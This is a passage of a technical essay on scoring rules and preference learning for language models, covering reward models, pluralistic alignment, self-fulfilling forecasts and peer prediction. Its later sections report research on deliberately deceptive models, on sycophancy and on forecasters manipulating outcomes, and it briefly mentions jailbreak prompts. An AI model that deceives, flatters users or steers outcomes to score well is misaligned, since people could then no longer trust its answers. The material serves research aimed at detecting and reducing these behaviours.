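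| Choice | Share of people | Best Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |

Even with unlimited data, the fitted model wrongly predicts that most people prefer b to a, though no other three numbers would get a better average log score. The fit does match each reply's average win rate, which is 60% for a, 70% for b and 20% for c. This average is the reply's *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by their Borda counts, whatever people's preferences are.

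The Borda count favours compromises. Nobody ranks b last, so preferring it to a may be defensible. But the count also depends on which replies are in the comparison set. If the set contains four paraphrases of a instead of one, a's average win rate is 54% and b's is 52%, so a overtakes b without any change in people's preferences. Replacing individual votes with the majority's choice in each comparison also puts a first, because a majority prefers a to each of the other replies. In practice a single network scores every reply, which adds another source of error. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that a reward model with shared parameters can rank two replies in the wrong order even when everyone agrees about them.

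### From 60–40 to 98–2

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β). A reward gap of ln 1.5 therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often the best policy gives the reply that 60% of people prefer.

| Reference model's share for that reply | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
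| 20% | 27% | 93.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% | over 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. The result is the same for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If the reference model gives two synonyms equal probability, a 52% preference for one of them becomes 69% at β = 0.1 and 99.97% at β = 0.01.

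The 60–40 split appears in only one cell of the table, where β = 1 and the reference model happens to assign the two replies equal probability.

### Preference collapse and the matching bonus

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it *preference collapse* when a policy virtually ignores minority preferences. They trace it to the reference model. If that model gives one of two replies almost no probability, the policy does too, even when the reward model is perfect and β is 1. When they sampled pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often gave nearly all of a pair's probability to one reply, while the reward model's predictions were spread much more evenly. This may be because a long reply is usually far less probable than a short one.

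Xiao and colleagues then ask what bonus R(π), a function of a reply's probability π, would make the policy match the reward model. The policy maximises Σ π·(r + R(π)). At the optimum, moving a little probability between replies doesn't raise this sum, so r plus the slope of π·R(π) must be the same for every reply. When the policy matches the reward model, r equals log π plus a constant, so the slope must be −log π plus a constant. This gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over the policy's replies, this is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference model.

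The same objective recovers a known target p when the reward is log p. Here the reward model learns log p from people's choices, so nobody needs to know p beforehand.

The bonus failed when Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to language. *Perplexity*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, rose to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. Meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones, the reward model was never trained to score them, and an entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over them. The corrected version applies the entropy bonus only to replies whose probability under the reference model meets a threshold, and applies the usual KL penalty to the rest.

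To test this version, Xiao and colleagues compared how the policy and the reward model split their probability between two replies. The average KL divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A divergence of 1.57 is still large, since a policy would have the same divergence if it put all its probability on a reply that the reward model gave only a 21% chance of winning. The Llama model's replies also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average. The test measures agreement with the reward model, which may not reflect human preferences accurately.

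Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but weaken it. A KL penalty rewards entropy and also rewards giving replies that the reference model finds likely, both with weight β. They give entropy its own weight, α, and the best policy becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

With α = 1, β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the majority's reply 20% of the time, the best policy gives that reply 57% of the time, much closer to 60% than the 27% and 93.5% in the table. Slocum and colleagues call the version with α = 1 a proper scoring rule "weighted by a reference policy prior". Because of this weighting, the match is exact only if the reference model gives each reply equal probability or β is zero.

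Reducing the reference model's influence also makes it less effective at filtering out unlikely text. If the reference model assigns one text a probability 10²⁰ times lower than another's, the new policy assigns it a probability only 100 times lower when their rewards are equal. In experiments with Mistral-7B models, quality fell as the entropy weight rose, and the best results lay between the usual penalty and full proportionality. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement in the data is noise, in which case exaggerating the majority preference helps. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of their datasets. On multiple-choice questions, raising the entropy weight cut the calibration error below that of the model before preference training, with similar accuracy.

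Removing the reference model altogether looks risky. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. At a learning rate that worked for KL-penalised training, every model trained with the bonus soon overoptimised, exploiting the reward model's errors instead of writing better summaries. At a lower rate, the smallest model trained stably, but it did about as well without the bonus. No run with the 2.8-billion-parameter model improved on the starting model. Each setting was run only once, and the experiments didn't test Xiao and colleagues' repaired version, which keeps the reference model for unlikely texts.

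### What pairwise choices cannot reveal

Suppose half the population ranks three replies a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Yet b is nobody's first choice in the polarised population, while a third of people rank it first in the mixed one. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same reward in both cases, so a policy that "matches preferences" produces b a third of the time, even in the population where nobody ranks it first.

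A better loss can't fix this, because the data are identical. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no method that learns only from pairwise shares can reproduce first-choice shares in general. Pairwise data do still limit what the first-choice shares can be. Anyone who ranks reply a first also prefers it to every other reply, so a's first-choice share can't exceed its lowest win rate against any other reply. When every pair splits evenly, any first-choice shares are possible as long as none is above one half. Kim and colleagues infer the set of possible shares and build a policy that gives each reply at least some fraction of its true share.

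Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons go against it. If it were worth only 1 point to the 20%, the average would be −0.6 and the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model, and prove that with hidden context, comparisons can't in general establish even which reply has the higher average value.

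Two choices by the same person reveal much more than two choices by different people, just as two tosses of one coin reveal more than single tosses of two coins. Everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c in the polarised population, but only a third of them do in the mixed one. With three replies, two choices per person are enough to find the first-choice shares, since the people who rank a first are those who pick it over both b and c. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences under mild assumptions about its structure, and asking people for the best of three replies works in a similar way. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) also argue for three-way preferences in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. If people name their favourite from a list, the log score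 on their answers elicits the first-choice shares for that list.

The alternative is to fill in the missing information with an assumption. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats alignment as learning a target distribution from comparisons, and proves that the KL error shrinks in proportion to 1/n if people's choices are related to the target in a particular way. The polarised population shows how much information such an assumption has to supply.

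### Giving each reply a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy replaces each reply's single score with a distribution of scores. In one version the distribution is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model then predicts that people choose a over b with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Another version gives probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. Both train with the log score on people's choices, as before.

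They tested this on a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. To measure the effect of this hidden context, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies rather than from the spread within each reply's distribution. With normal curves, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data shows that the method detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels for which one raters had used.

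A wide distribution can also be a warning. *Jailbreak* prompts are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, often by making harm look helpful. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the harmful reply above a safe one. All three rows use the combined data, and the cautious version ranks replies by the bottom 1% of their score distributions.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
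|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| List of possible scores, ordinary use | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of possible scores, cautious use | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the ordinary one until Siththaranjan and colleagues used its spread. But we can't treat that spread as a measure of how much people disagree. In the polarised population, narrow and wide curves with equal means both predict an even split on every pair, so they get the same log score. The loss also treats the scores of two replies as independent draws, although one person judges both. Some disagreement leaves no pattern across many comparisons, so the method can only detect the kind that does, such as the disagreement produced by the mixed instructions.

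### Ensembles that divide as people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of reward models with weights that sum to 1. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the models that score one reply higher equals the share of people who prefer that reply. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which compares averages over many questions. Two reward models are enough for the example that Bradley-Terry could not fit: one ranks the replies a, b, c and has weight 0.6, and the other ranks them b, c, a and has weight 0.4.

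Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that an ensemble needs only on the order of 1/ε members for an average squared gap of ε. An ensemble can achieve this by copying the preferences of k people chosen at random. If a share p of the population prefers one reply, the expected squared gap is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five members are therefore enough for an average squared gap of 0.01, or about ten percentage points, however many people and replies there are. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general unless P = NP, even for one prompt and with every pairwise share known.

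They also prove a limit on how much weight outliers can have, but it does little on contested questions. A reward model counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with a random person more than twice as often as the best possible reward model does. If people split 60–40 on every pair, the best reward model disagrees 40% of the time, so an outlier would have to disagree more than 80% of the time. No reward model can, because even one that always sides with the minority disagrees only 60% of the time.

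In practice, the ensemble is built one member at a time. The first reward model learns to predict the share of people who preferred each reply, with squared error as the loss. The next learns to predict what remains after subtracting the first model's votes. All the weights are readjusted after each addition. The squared error contains noise because only a few people judge each pair. With four raters and a true share of 60%, the noise adds 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06 on average. This amount is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

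They trained eight reward models, starting from Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets with several judgements per comparison. (In one of these, PersonalLLM, the judgements came from other models instead of people.) On new prompts, an ensemble needed only two to four members to have a lower squared error than the best possible single model that always votes with the majority, and the gains levelled off at around six members. This benchmark is lenient, because a model that always votes with the majority has a squared error of 0.16 on a 60–40 pair, while a Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% and have none.

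The stronger argument for an ensemble is that each member can train its own policy in the next stage of training. A developer can then pick a policy at random by weight for each request. The replies still reflect the distribution of preferences even if each policy collapses onto its highest-scoring reply, because the weights represent that distribution. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues approximated this stage by using each member to rank 100 sampled replies to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed between members.

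Different distributions of rankings can produce the same pairwise shares, and pairwise calibration can't distinguish them. If people split evenly on every pair of three options, an ensemble divided equally between the rankings a > b > c and c > b > a is perfectly calibrated, and so is one divided equally among all six possible rankings. If we sample a ranking and take its top option, the first ensemble never produces b, while the second produces it a third of the time. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept this limitation and aim for any ensemble that matches the pairwise shares.

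### Frequencies, ranges of views and individual users

Suppose a user asks whether a city should have more car-free streets, and half the residents want many more, 30% want more with exemptions and 20% want no change. Researchers disagree about what a faithful model should do:

- *Distributional pluralism*: give the three answers in 50%, 30% and 20% of conversations.
- *Overton pluralism*: present the range of views that people reasonably hold, whatever their shares.
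- *Steerable pluralism*: answer from a stated perspective, such as that of someone with limited mobility.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works on these aims and related subjects. Twenty-nine state both an aim and a population of real people to compare against. Some have more than one aim or population, which gives 38 combinations, of which 18 are distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton.

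Matching the frequencies of people's answers works well for simulating a survey, and it preserves variety when millions of people ask for a story. It is an odd way to give advice, because each user sees only one sampled answer and can't tell whether half of people hold that view or a fifth. If the question has a right answer, matching would also give some users a popular mistake. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer. Presenting a range of views avoids giving each user one view at random, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a log score on people's answers can't determine that.

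*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* instead adapts to each user. It infers a hidden description of the user and conditions both the reward model and the policy on it. This could satisfy a minority whose preferences would lose out under a single policy. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues worry that extreme personalisation reinforces people's biases, which is one reason they prefer a small ensemble. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a separate problem, because predicting what one user likes doesn't show that a system represents a population.

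Anyone who claims that a model matches human response frequencies also has to specify the population. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' distributions still matches the overall 50–50 split, even though its total variation distance from each group is 0.6. Comparing the model with smaller groups reveals such errors, but those groups have fewer respondents, so the target distribution is less certain.

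### Predicting preferences and acting on them

Even a perfect forecast of people's preferences does not determine which reply to give. In the 60–40 case, always giving the majority's reply gives 60% of users the reply they prefer. Choosing each reply at random in proportion to its share does so only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, the same kind of loss the rain forecaster suffers by randomising her answers. Showing both replies gives everyone the one they prefer, but they have more to read.

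With three replies, methods can disagree even about which single reply is best. In the earlier population, 60% rank the replies *a*, *b*, *c* and 40% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A Bradley-Terry reward model with an even reference and β = 0.1 leads to a policy that gives *b* 95% of the time. *Nash learning from human feedback* aims for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, which here always gives *a*. A policy that matched people's first choices would give *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40%. The Nash method does sometimes randomise, such as when majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, but its proportions are set to make the policy hard to beat and needn't match the share of people who prefer each reply.

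These are choices among voting rules, and a developer can make them without noticing. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list pluralistic preference aggregation among the field's unsolved problems. A developer can keep the choice visible by separating the weighting of preferences from the generation of replies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contrasts RLHF, which builds a particular weighting of preferences into the model that generates replies, with a system that leaves the generator fixed and selects among its outputs. With the second system, a developer can test the preference forecasts with a proper score and change the selection rule without retraining the generator.

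The log score gives raters no reason to state their true preferences, because it only rewards the reward model for predicting the choices they state. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport. If the 60% who rank the replies a, b, c claim to rank them a, c, b, the average win rate of b drops from 70% to 40%, and their favourite, a, ranks first. Kim and colleagues design their policy to limit such gains. A group that misreports can raise its favourite's probability only up to a bound that depends on the group's size, and it can make its favourite certain only if it includes everyone.

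## When the report changes the outcome or the outcome is never seen

A strictly proper score makes honesty optimal only if the report has no effect on the outcome and somebody eventually observes the outcome. Both conditions hold for a forecast of tomorrow's rain. McCarthy stated the first as an assumption in 1956 (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The first condition fails for a published forecast of a bank run, which may frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. The second fails when a model answers questions that nobody can check.

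### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose that when a newspaper reports a probability p of a bank run, the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.6p. An honest report must match the probability after readers react to it, so p = 0.1 + 0.6p. The only solution is 0.25, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.1875. But if the newspaper reports 0, the probability of a run falls to 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.1, so the Brier loss rewards a false report.

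If a forecaster reports probability p for a run, and the probability of a run after the report is f, her expected Brier loss is f(1 − f) + (p − f)². Normally she can reduce only the second term, her squared error, but here she can also reduce the first by choosing a report that makes the outcome more predictable.

| Report p | Probability f after the report | Uncertainty f(1 − f) | Error (p − f)² | Expected Brier loss |
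|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The log score rules out a report of 0, but the best report is still only about 0.05, below the true probability of about 0.13.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a report that stays correct after publication a *fixed point*. They prove that if the report's influence on the outcome follows a smooth random pattern, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never the best report. The error added by a small step away from a fixed point is squared, so it is tiny, while the uncertainty changes in direct proportion to the step.

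There can also be several fixed points. In another bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a report of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would prove correct. But under the Brier loss, the best report is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely. The forecaster gains by causing the run because a nearly certain event is easy to predict.

### Choosing a score that limits the error

For a yes-or-no event, we can calculate how far the best report is from the truth. If G is the convex curve behind the score and the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

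p − f(p) = f′(p)·G′(p)/G″(p).

Here f′(p) is the strength of the report's influence, 0.6 in the newspaper example. The error is small if G's slope is small relative to its curvature. With G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, so K = 60 reduces the error to 0.01. The newspaper would report 0.275, and the true probability would be 0.265.

Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential scores of this kind to prove that, for yes-or-no events, a proper score can make the error as small as we like if we know a limit on how strongly the report influences the outcome. But with K = 60, bets priced near 0.75 have about three million times the weight of bets priced near 0.5, so a model would learn almost nothing about probabilities near 0.5. Any score with such a guarantee has this problem, because the variation in stakes must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

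With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the worst-case error is at least proportional to its strength. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear patterns of influence over five outcomes. Under the Brier loss, the best report was on average 0.100 away from the probabilities it produced and 0.152 away from the fixed point. For comparison, moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1. Real influence won't look like these random patterns, so the figures are only a rough guide.

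### Training that ignores the influence

A forecaster has no reason to steer events if her training objective treats the outcome's probability as fixed. Suppose the newspaper's model starts by reporting 0. The probability of a run is then 0.1, so retraining on the resulting data moves the report to 0.1, which raises the probability to 0.16. Further rounds raise the probability to 0.196, 0.218 and 0.231, and the reports approach 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and similar methods lead to fixed points under suitable conditions.

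This removes the incentive to choose between fixed points, but it doesn't lead to a good one. In the example with three fixed points, retraining ends at 10% if the starting report is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above 60%.

Training on past events doesn't reward a model for influencing them, because a forecast can't change what has already happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes how manipulation could still appear. A model might learn to search for the report with the highest expected score and keep doing this after deployment, when its reports do affect events. Competition between models could also favour those that make self-fulfilling predictions.

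Some forecasts have no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues consider a forecast of a Covid-19 outbreak that leads officials to order social distancing whenever the reported probability is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the outbreak and nothing else does, an outbreak never follows a report above 50% and always follows a report of 50% or less. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making *conditional forecasts*, giving the probability of an outbreak as 100% without distancing and 0% with it. These probabilities don't depend on the report if it affects the outcome only through the decision to order distancing.

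Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only an estimate of the forecaster's error, leaving out the uncertainty that she could manipulate. If we could observe two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ after the same report, coded as 0 or 1, the expected value of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) would be (p − f)². Every fixed point would then have an expected loss of 0, the lowest possible. But a newspaper usually sees only one outcome for each forecast about a bank.

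### Forecasts used to choose an action

Using conditional forecasts to make a decision creates a new incentive problem. Suppose a manager can fund either project A, which would succeed with probability 0.5, or project B, with probability 0.25. She asks an expert for both probabilities and funds the project with the higher one. She can score only the forecast for that project, because nobody will find out how the other would have gone.

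If the expert is honest, the manager funds A, and his expected Brier loss is 0.25. If he says that A has only a 0.2 chance of success, she funds B, and his expected loss falls to 0.1875. He gains by steering her to the worse project because its outcome is easier to predict. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave this example in 2010, using the log score instead of the Brier score. They proved that if the manager always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that she gets the best option.

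In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that the manager can elicit honest forecasts if she randomises. Suppose she funds the project with the better forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, then divides the expert's loss by the probability of the choice she made. His expected loss becomes

0.9 × (loss on A)/0.9 + 0.1 × (loss on B)/0.1,

which is simply the sum of his expected losses on the two projects. The sum is the same whichever project she favours, so steering her achieves nothing. Reporting 0.2 for A now only adds 0.3², or 0.09, to his expected loss.

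The drawback is that the manager funds the worse project a tenth of the time. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible option at random, however small its probability. Very small probabilities also require very large amounts of training data, since the outcomes of unlikely choices rarely appear in it.

*Decision scoring rules* instead reward the expert according to the result of the decision. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that a decision maker can get the best action by letting the expert choose it and rewarding him in proportion to how well it turns out. If the expert gets 1 point when the funded project succeeds, he wants the manager to fund A. But he has no reason to report exactly 0.5 for A, because any number higher than his report for B has the same effect.

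Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score fixes this. For example, the expert could get 1 point if the funded project succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus his Brier loss in either case. This is the RLCR reward, with the choice of project in place of the choice of answer. The expert can't gain by steering the manager to a worse project, just as a model can't gain under RLCR by deliberately answering wrongly.

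The expert's forecast for B, the unfunded project, still goes unscored, so he can report anything that doesn't make the manager choose B. The manager also has to be able to state what counts as success. This is easy for one project with a clear target but hard for decisions with many kinds of consequences. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or her ability to report it honestly.

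An expert may also care about the decision for reasons unrelated to his score, for example because he works on project B. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies scoring rules for this situation, which ordinary proper scores do not account for.

### Competition between forecasters

Hudson avoids both random choices and a list of the manager's preferences by using two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's score is the amount by which his forecast for the chosen project outscores the others' on average, so the forecasters' scores always sum to zero. For each project, the manager believes the most favourable forecast she receives.

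Suppose two forecasters both say that A has a 0.2 chance of success and B has a 0.25 chance. The manager funds B, and both forecasters expect a score of zero. Either can do better by reporting his honest estimate for A, which is 0.5. The manager then funds A, where his expected Brier loss is 0.25 and his rival's is 0.34, so he expects to gain 0.09. A forecaster can't benefit merely from making the outcome more predictable, because that helps his rival equally.

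Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager funds the best project and receives honest forecasts for it. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that each treats the others' reports as fixed. Two copies of a model that always gave identical reports would each score zero whatever they reported.

Hudson trained networks in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using updates that took account of the networks' effect on the decision. Without competition, the networks' accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. The forecasters could disagree in these experiments, which the proof doesn't allow, but Hudson has not tested the method on real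 data.

### When ratings stand in for the truth

When nobody can observe the truth, developers often train on people's ratings. A strictly proper score then elicits the probability that a rater will approve of a claim. Suppose raters mark true claims as correct 90% of the time and false claims as correct 30% of the time. If a claim has probability p of being true given everything the model has learned, the model's best report is

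0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

A claim that is certainly false gets a report of 0.3. Developers who know these error rates can recover p by subtracting 0.3 from the report and dividing the result by 0.6.

This correction fails if the error rates differ between claims. If 80% of raters mark a popular misconception as correct, the model's best report is 0.8, even when all its evidence shows that the claim is false, and the correction turns this into a probability of 0.83. Hiring more raters averages out careless mistakes, but not a mistake that most of them share.

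Raters may also reward something other than accuracy, since people often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*). Training on their judgements can therefore produce *sycophancy*, in which a model adapts its answers to what the user seems to believe.

### Peer prediction

Even when the truth is never observed, one person's report can provide evidence about another's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses this to reward honest ratings.

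Suppose half the restaurants in a town please 90% of their diners and the other half please 60%. Someone who enjoyed her meal at an unfamiliar restaurant thinks there is a 60% chance that it is one of the better ones, so she expects another diner to enjoy it with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. Someone who disliked her meal thinks there is only a 20% chance that it is one of the better ones, so she puts that probability at 0.66.

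*Peer prediction* converts each diner's rating into a forecast of the probability that another diner liked the food. "Liked" becomes a forecast of 0.78 and "disliked" a forecast of 0.66, and the town applies the Brier loss to that forecast once another diner has given a rating. The unhappy diner believes the probability is 0.66, so saying "disliked" is best for her if the other diner is honest. Saying "liked" would raise her expected loss by 0.12², or 0.0144. If the town instead paid diners for agreeing with each other, she would say that she liked the food, because most other diners probably did.

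Honesty is a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that no diner can gain by lying if all the others are honest. However, the town must know the proportions in advance to convert ratings into forecasts, and all the diners must have the same view of them.

There are also equilibria in which the ratings contain no information. If everyone always says "liked", nobody gains by saying anything else. Each diner's loss is then (1 − 0.78)², or about 0.05, which is lower than the average loss of about 0.18 when everyone reports honestly.

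### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec found a way to score answers without knowing the proportions. His *Bayesian truth serum* asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how everyone will answer. A person who gives answer k receives

log(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α·Σⱼ x̄ⱼ·log(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is her prediction of that share, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and α is a positive weight. The first part, the *information score*, rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part is minus α times the KL divergence between the actual shares and her prediction, so it rewards accurate predictions as the log score does.

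The next table applies this to a large group of honest diners. Those who liked the food predict that 78% will say they liked it, and those who disliked it predict 66%.

| Restaurant | Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predictions | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases 90% | Liked | 0.90 | 0.77 | +0.16 |
| Pleases 90% | Disliked | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.83 |
| Pleases 60% | Liked | 0.60 | 0.73 | −0.20 |
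| Pleases 60% | Disliked | 0.40 | 0.26 | +0.42 |

An unhappy diner thinks there is an 80% chance that the restaurant pleases only 60% of its diners. Her expected information score is therefore +0.17 if she says "disliked" and −0.12 if she says "liked". For someone who enjoyed the food, the expected score is +0.02 for saying "liked" and −0.33 for saying "disliked". Honest answers have higher expected scores because people treat their own experience as evidence about others, so each person expects her own opinion to be more common than the whole group predicts.

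Prelec's result requires a large group of people who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. Each person's opinion must be an independent draw from that distribution, and different opinions must lead to different expectations about other people's opinions. People must also expect everyone else to answer honestly. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later designed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people.

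Even a Bayesian truth serum that works perfectly elicits only what people believe, which may be false. If most people believe a myth, most honest answers will repeat it.

### Equilibria without information

Empty agreement scores lower under the truth serum than under simple peer prediction. If everyone says "liked" and predicts that everyone will say so, the actual and predicted shares are equal and everyone scores zero. The honest diners have an average information score of about 0.06, so honesty scores higher on average if α is below 1. But at α = 1 the scores always sum to zero, so an honest group's total score is no higher than that of a group that ignores the food.

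Another approach pays two diners when their ratings of the same restaurant match and charges them when their ratings of different restaurants match. In the example, honest diners' ratings match 67% of the time for the same restaurant and 62.5% of the time for different restaurants, so they gain 0.045 on average. Diners who always say "liked" match every time in both cases, so they gain nothing.

None of these methods can distinguish an honest group from one that reverses every answer. If all the diners say "liked" when they mean "disliked" and vice versa, their answers agree just as often and predict each other just as well.

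### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small language model, the "expert", to score answers from larger ones. An answer's score is

log P(another model's answer, given this answer) − log P(another model's answer),

where the expert supplies both probabilities. If reading one answer raises the expert's probability of another from 0.2 to 0.5, the first answer earns log 2.5, or about 0.92. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays better, if all the models share the same prior beliefs. When beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately optimal with enough varied participants and experts.

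One test of the method started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 50,000 deceptive answers. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores restored most of the accuracy it had lost. This worked better than training on the judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model, even though the expert used for peer prediction had only 135 million parameters. In separate tests, models acting as judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

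In the training experiment, though, only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive. The other three gave ordinary answers, so a deceptive answer was unlikely to help predict theirs. Qiu and colleagues describe collusion between models as an open problem that their theorems don't cover.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes a method that needs no training. Several models judge a generator's answers under rules that make judging truthfully each model's best strategy, whatever the others do. The method improved factual accuracy on several benchmarks, but it applies only to factual questions.

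### The truth serum as a reward

Mytsyk and colleagues use the Bayesian truth serum as the reward in GRPO. After the user states an opinion, the model answers a true-or-false question 64 times, each time also predicting how people will answer. The method treats the 64 replies as survey responses, so training needs no correct answers.

Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 changed its answer on 23% of 100 test questions when the user stated an opinion. Training with the truth serum reduced this rate to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. Supervised training on correct answers reduced the rate to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum is useful mainly when correct answers are scarce.

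The theory probably doesn't explain this improvement. Rewarding the information score alone made the model give the same answer to every question, which Mytsyk and colleagues had expected because nothing then kept the predictions accurate. But rewarding predictions alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward did, even though the prediction score doesn't depend on a reply's own answer in the theory. Witkowski and Parkes's version has a stronger guarantee for small groups, but it did not significantly reduce sycophancy. A method with a weaker guarantee, which rewards agreement more when the answer is rare, worked about as well as the original.

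On the same questions, three of the four other models showed no significant reduction in sycophancy. Sycophancy fell in the fourth, Phi-3, but the researchers had to choose the saved version by checking its accuracy against the correct answers, because the automatic rule picked one that gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion. Once all the replies agree and predict full agreement, every reward is zero, so GRPO has no signal to undo the collapse.

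### Peers that make the same mistakes

Separate runs of one model share all its misconceptions, and different models share many of them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

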